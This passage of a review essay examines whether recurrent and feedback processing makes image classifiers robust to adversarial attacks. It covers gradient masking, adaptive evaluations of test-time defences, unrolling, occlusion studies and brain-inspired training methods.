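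(The ordinary network has only one pass, so both versions of each attack are the same for it.)

Under the most damaging attack on each network, accuracy was 48.9% with feedback and 42.3% without it. On the clothing pictures, the gain after adversarial training was only one to two and a half percentage points. Even these gains may not be due entirely to feedback, because the training also differed. The researchers trained the feedback network to generate the features of the clean picture when given an attacked one, and the ordinary network had no equivalent training.

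*Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* (2023) describes a different design, in which a second network uses the first network's output to estimate the perturbation. The system subtracts this estimate from the image, and the first network classifies the corrected version. The cycle can run several times.

### How repeated steps can hide a weakness

An attack on the network's final answer should lower accuracy at least as much as an attack on its first pass, because an attacker could reuse the first-pass perturbations. Yet when Huang and colleagues averaged the passes, the network got 55.0% right under the attack on its final answer and 48.7% under the attack on its first pass. When they ran the feedback down to a slightly earlier layer, the figures were 67.4% and 45.6%. The attack on the final answer clearly missed perturbations that worked.

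Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The attacker had to approximate some gradients because parts of the network switch abruptly between two rules. The attacker also had to trace the attack's effects through every pass, which made the network in effect several times deeper.

To deal with this, they sensibly reported the lower figure as the main result and tried an attack that uses no gradients. It estimates which way to change the pixels by making small random changes and observing the effect. This attack was much less effective than PGD on the ordinary network, but nearly as effective on the feedback network's last pass (51.5% against 49.4%). This suggests that PGD was getting little useful information from the feedback network's gradients, and that a better attack might reduce the gain further.

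The calculation of a gradient shows how repetition can cause this. Let $h_t$ be the network's activity after step $t$, and $J$ the quantity the attacker wants to reduce. If the picture $X$ enters only at the start, the effect of a pixel on $J$ is a product with one factor for every step:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_T} \cdot \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_1}{\partial h_0} \cdot \frac{\partial h_0}{\partial X}$$

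Suppose each step shrinks the effect of changing a pixel to a tenth of its size. After 50 steps the effect is $10^{-50}$ of its original size, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attacker can't tell whether to brighten or darken the pixel.

A gradient of zero means that a tiny change has no effect, but a slightly larger one still might. If a marble rolls into one of two valleys, moving its starting point by a millimetre won't change where it stops unless the move takes it over the ridge between them, and you can't tell from its stopping place where the ridge is. Similarly, a network may settle on "cat" for nearly every picture close to the original and on "dog" for a few that are just as close. An attack on an earlier step may find those few because the gradients there haven't yet disappeared.

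Loops aren't the only cause of misleading gradients. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes small feedforward networks that learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Under PGD, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 5% to 56%. Under a stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, the reward-trained network got 16.7% right and an ordinary one 15.4%. (The two tests evidently used different settings, since the ordinary network did better in the second.)

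### Nine defences under stronger attacks

Testing whether a defence really makes a network more robust requires attacks adapted to that defence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) used such attacks on nine published defences that run repeated calculations on each picture before answering. Some clean up the picture, while others adjust the network or its activity.

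They chose methods to suit each defence. When a step had no usable gradient, they replaced it with a simpler approximation to calculate the attack. When a defence included randomness, they averaged over many runs. They also computed perturbations on the underlying network and transferred them to the defended one, and tried an attack that uses only the final label.

All nine defences did worse than their developers had reported. The table shows four of them on CIFAR-10.

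| What the defence does | Accuracy reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Same network without the defence | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the activity in each layer to reduce a reconstruction error | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Lets activity evolve towards a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
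| Cleans the picture using a second task that needs no labels | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

(ε was 2/255 for the first defence and 8/255 for the others.)

Four of the nine made an already robust network slightly weaker. One of these was the second defence in the table, whose original score came from a flaw in the test. Its developers had computed perturbations on the underlying network and transferred them to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network, and it had failed on most pictures because the underlying network was fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" pictures were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the strongest perturbation found for each picture, even if it had not fooled the underlying network, the apparent advantage disappeared.

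These defences only loosely resemble recurrent processing in the brain. Five of the nine compute their corrections by gradient descent, and nobody suggests that the visual cortex does this within a few hundred milliseconds. The first defence in the table is most like Huang and colleagues' network, since both use a reconstruction to correct the network's activity. Croce and colleagues did not attack Huang and colleagues' network, so its gain of 6.6 points may be real. But the record of similar defences is a good reason to doubt the gain until someone attacks the network in the same way.

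Repetition helped in at least one case, where the generative model raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%. That figure is an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. Adversarially trained feedforward networks did better in a tiny fraction of the running time.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes a much bolder claim. It describes a network of artificial oscillators, units that influence one another's rhythms over repeated updates. The network learned partly by prediction and was not trained on attacked images, yet it reportedly kept 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Both scores were measured with the version of AutoAttack for networks whose outputs vary randomly.

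If the perturbations were of the usual size for CIFAR-10, the first score would be higher than the 73.7% achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues' best adversarially trained network, and it would be the strongest evidence so far that recurrent dynamics can make a network robust. But as Croce and colleagues warn, AutoAttack was designed for networks that don't adjust themselves while answering, so a high score on it is less convincing for a network of interacting oscillators than for an ordinary one. An attack tailored to the oscillators would be a much better test. The paper also attributes the robustness to the combination of the oscillators and predictive training, so even a genuine result wouldn't show that recurrence alone is enough.

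### What unrolling does to the claim

Engineers can unroll a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a deeper feedforward network that gives the same answers and is therefore equally robust. So a network doesn't need recurrent connections to resist attack.

Recurrence might make a network more robust by adding processing steps, in which case any sufficiently deep network could benefit. Or it might help by forcing the network to use the same connections at every step, which limits what it can learn. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare a recurrent network with two feedforward networks, one with the same depth and one with the same number of connections. Huang and colleagues compared their recurrent network with one that made a single pass, so their result can't show whether any benefit came from the loops or from the additional computation.

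Feedforward and recurrent networks can be very similar. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe research on residual networks, a very common feedforward design whose layers mostly make small adjustments to the output of earlier ones. Forcing these layers to share their connections makes the network equivalent to a recurrent one, and it remained about as accurate on standard tests. The research did not measure resistance to attack.

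Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still think recurrence matters, partly because a recurrent network can stop early on easy images. In one study they cite, a recurrent network that ran until it reached a chosen level of confidence was about as accurate as three feedforward networks when using the same average amount of computation. This flexibility might not help much against an attack, because if a perturbation makes the network confident in a wrong answer on the first pass, it will stop before it can correct the error.

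Unrolling also helps attackers, since they can calculate gradients through the whole unrolled network as they would for any other network. The calculation may still fail because of the vanishing gradients described above.

### Recurrent networks on hidden and cluttered objects

Maniquet and colleagues tested whether recurrent connections help networks recognize pictures thought to require recurrent processing in people. They hid 40% or 80% of an object, placed it on a cluttered background or scrambled some of its detail. As expected, masks lowered people's accuracy on the harder pictures but not significantly on the easier ones. The researchers then tested 15 networks on the pictures, some feedforward and some with lateral connections, feedback or both.

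Larger networks, meaning those with more adjustable connections, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). Recurrence made no significant difference once size was taken into account (p = 0.34). The most accurate network, by about 10%, was VGG16, a large feedforward network. Recurrence looks more useful if size is measured by the number of units, because loops improve accuracy without adding units.

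Surprisingly, larger recurrent networks made errors that were less like people's than smaller ones did (a correlation of −0.84), while feedforward networks showed no such pattern. Feedforward networks also matched people's errors slightly better than recurrent networks did, both with and without a mask after the picture. If recurrent networks work more like an undisturbed human brain, they should match people's errors best when there is no mask.

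Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) had more encouraging results in an earlier study, *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*. They trained very small networks to recognise digits, clothes and household objects partly hidden behind other objects. The recurrent networks did better than feedforward ones with a similar number of adjustable connections. Over four steps, their activity for a partly hidden object became more like their activity for the same object in full view, and later steps corrected some wrong first answers. This resembles what Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly propose for a partly hidden bicycle.

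Training may explain why the two studies disagree. Ernst and colleagues trained their networks on partly hidden objects, so the recurrent connections could learn to compensate for the hidden parts. Maniquet and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary photographs and used the difficult pictures only for testing. They suggest that training on difficult pictures might produce larger differences between the designs. Ernst and colleagues' networks also had only two layers and used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, conditions very different from ordinary object recognition.

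Neither study used adversarial images. A network that has learned to fill in a missing wheel may not have learned to ignore a misleading texture, and an attacker with full access to the network can target its recurrent processing as well as its first feedforward pass.

### Thinking for longer about a picture

Many current AI models accept both pictures and text, and some write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Like recurrence, this reasoning gives them extra computation on a hard picture, and each new word depends on the words before it, but it resembles recurrent processing in the visual cortex only loosely.

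The model usually encodes the picture once, and its reasoning can use that encoding but not change it. This is more like a participant in a masking experiment thinking about a picture for two seconds after it disappears than like feedback changing the response in V1. Some models can also enlarge part of the picture and encode it again, which is closer to moving the eyes to take another look.

If longer reasoning makes such a model resist attacked images, this would support the idea that time to think protects people. For example, a person who sees an odd texture on an otherwise normal cat can work out that the texture is irrelevant. The same result would be much weaker evidence for the first view, which concerns fast corrections within the visual system. As with the nine defences, the result would also depend on whether the attacker targeted the model's final answer or only its first encoding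 of the picture.

### Robustness without loops

The most reliable gains so far have come from training. The best of Reznik and colleagues' four adversarially trained feedforward networks classified 62% of photographs correctly after an attack of 4/255. The photographs were full-sized and came from many classes, which makes the task harder than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 73.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 48.9% for Huang and colleagues' feedback network.

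This comparison shows that a network can become much more robust without any loops. It isn't a fair test of feedback, because Bartoldson and colleagues, who were studying how far robustness improves with scale, used far more computing power.

Public rankings can't settle which approach is better either. Croce and colleagues note that RobustBench, the best-known ranking of robust networks, excludes networks that optimise anything while answering, because standard attacks can't evaluate them reliably. This rule excludes some of the repeated corrections described above, regardless of how well they work.

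People become robust without adversarial training, and other kinds of training are closer to human experience. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated how sight develops from birth to age 25. Newborns have blurred vision, see little colour and miss faint contrasts. The researchers applied these limits to the training pictures, then gradually lifted the limits. In one version, each round of training stood for about two months of life.

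At the strongest setting tested, this raised a feedforward network's accuracy under PGD from 11% to 39%. Under a simpler, single-step attack, it rose from 17% to 40%. All the networks were tested on sharp images, so the gain can't come from blurring away the perturbation. The researchers also report better resistance to "black-box attacks", but these were random noise rather than perturbations designed to mislead.

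Reduced sensitivity to faint contrasts, rather than blur, was the main reason for the improvement. When Lu and colleagues simulated each limit separately, it increased robustness the most and did the most to make the network judge objects by shape. On pictures whose shape and texture suggested different classes, an ordinary network followed shape 34% of the time. This rose to 41% with early blur alone and 73% with reduced contrast sensitivity alone.

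Training guided by brain recordings also makes networks more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to classify photographs and to make their activity resemble that of a human visual area. Networks were more robust when the area guiding them was further up the ventral stream from V1. Neither random signals nor real recordings paired with the wrong pictures produced the same benefit, so the networks must have gained something from how the brain responds to particular images.

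One possible explanation is that the brain data led the networks to rely on coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies) instead of fine detail. Shao and colleagues checked which patterns the attacks exploited. The more robust networks relied more on coarse patterns, and also on a middle band of frequencies that seems particularly important for human object recognition. Reliance on this middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

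The researchers then tried to produce the robustness directly by scrambling everything outside the chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Networks that learned to rely on the middle band became no more robust, and sometimes less. Networks that learned to rely on coarse patterns became only modestly more robust, although their reliance had shifted much further than in the networks guided by brain data. The preference for certain spatial frequencies therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust.

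These networks benefited without having recurrent connections, which counts against the idea that a system must use recurrent processing when it processes an adversarial image. But brain recordings may include the results of recurrent processing, especially in higher areas. A feedforward network could then learn to approximate in one pass what the brain reaches after several. To help test this, researchers could guide one network with the first 100 ms of IT activity and another with later activity. If recurrence makes the brain's responses robust, the later activity should give more protection.
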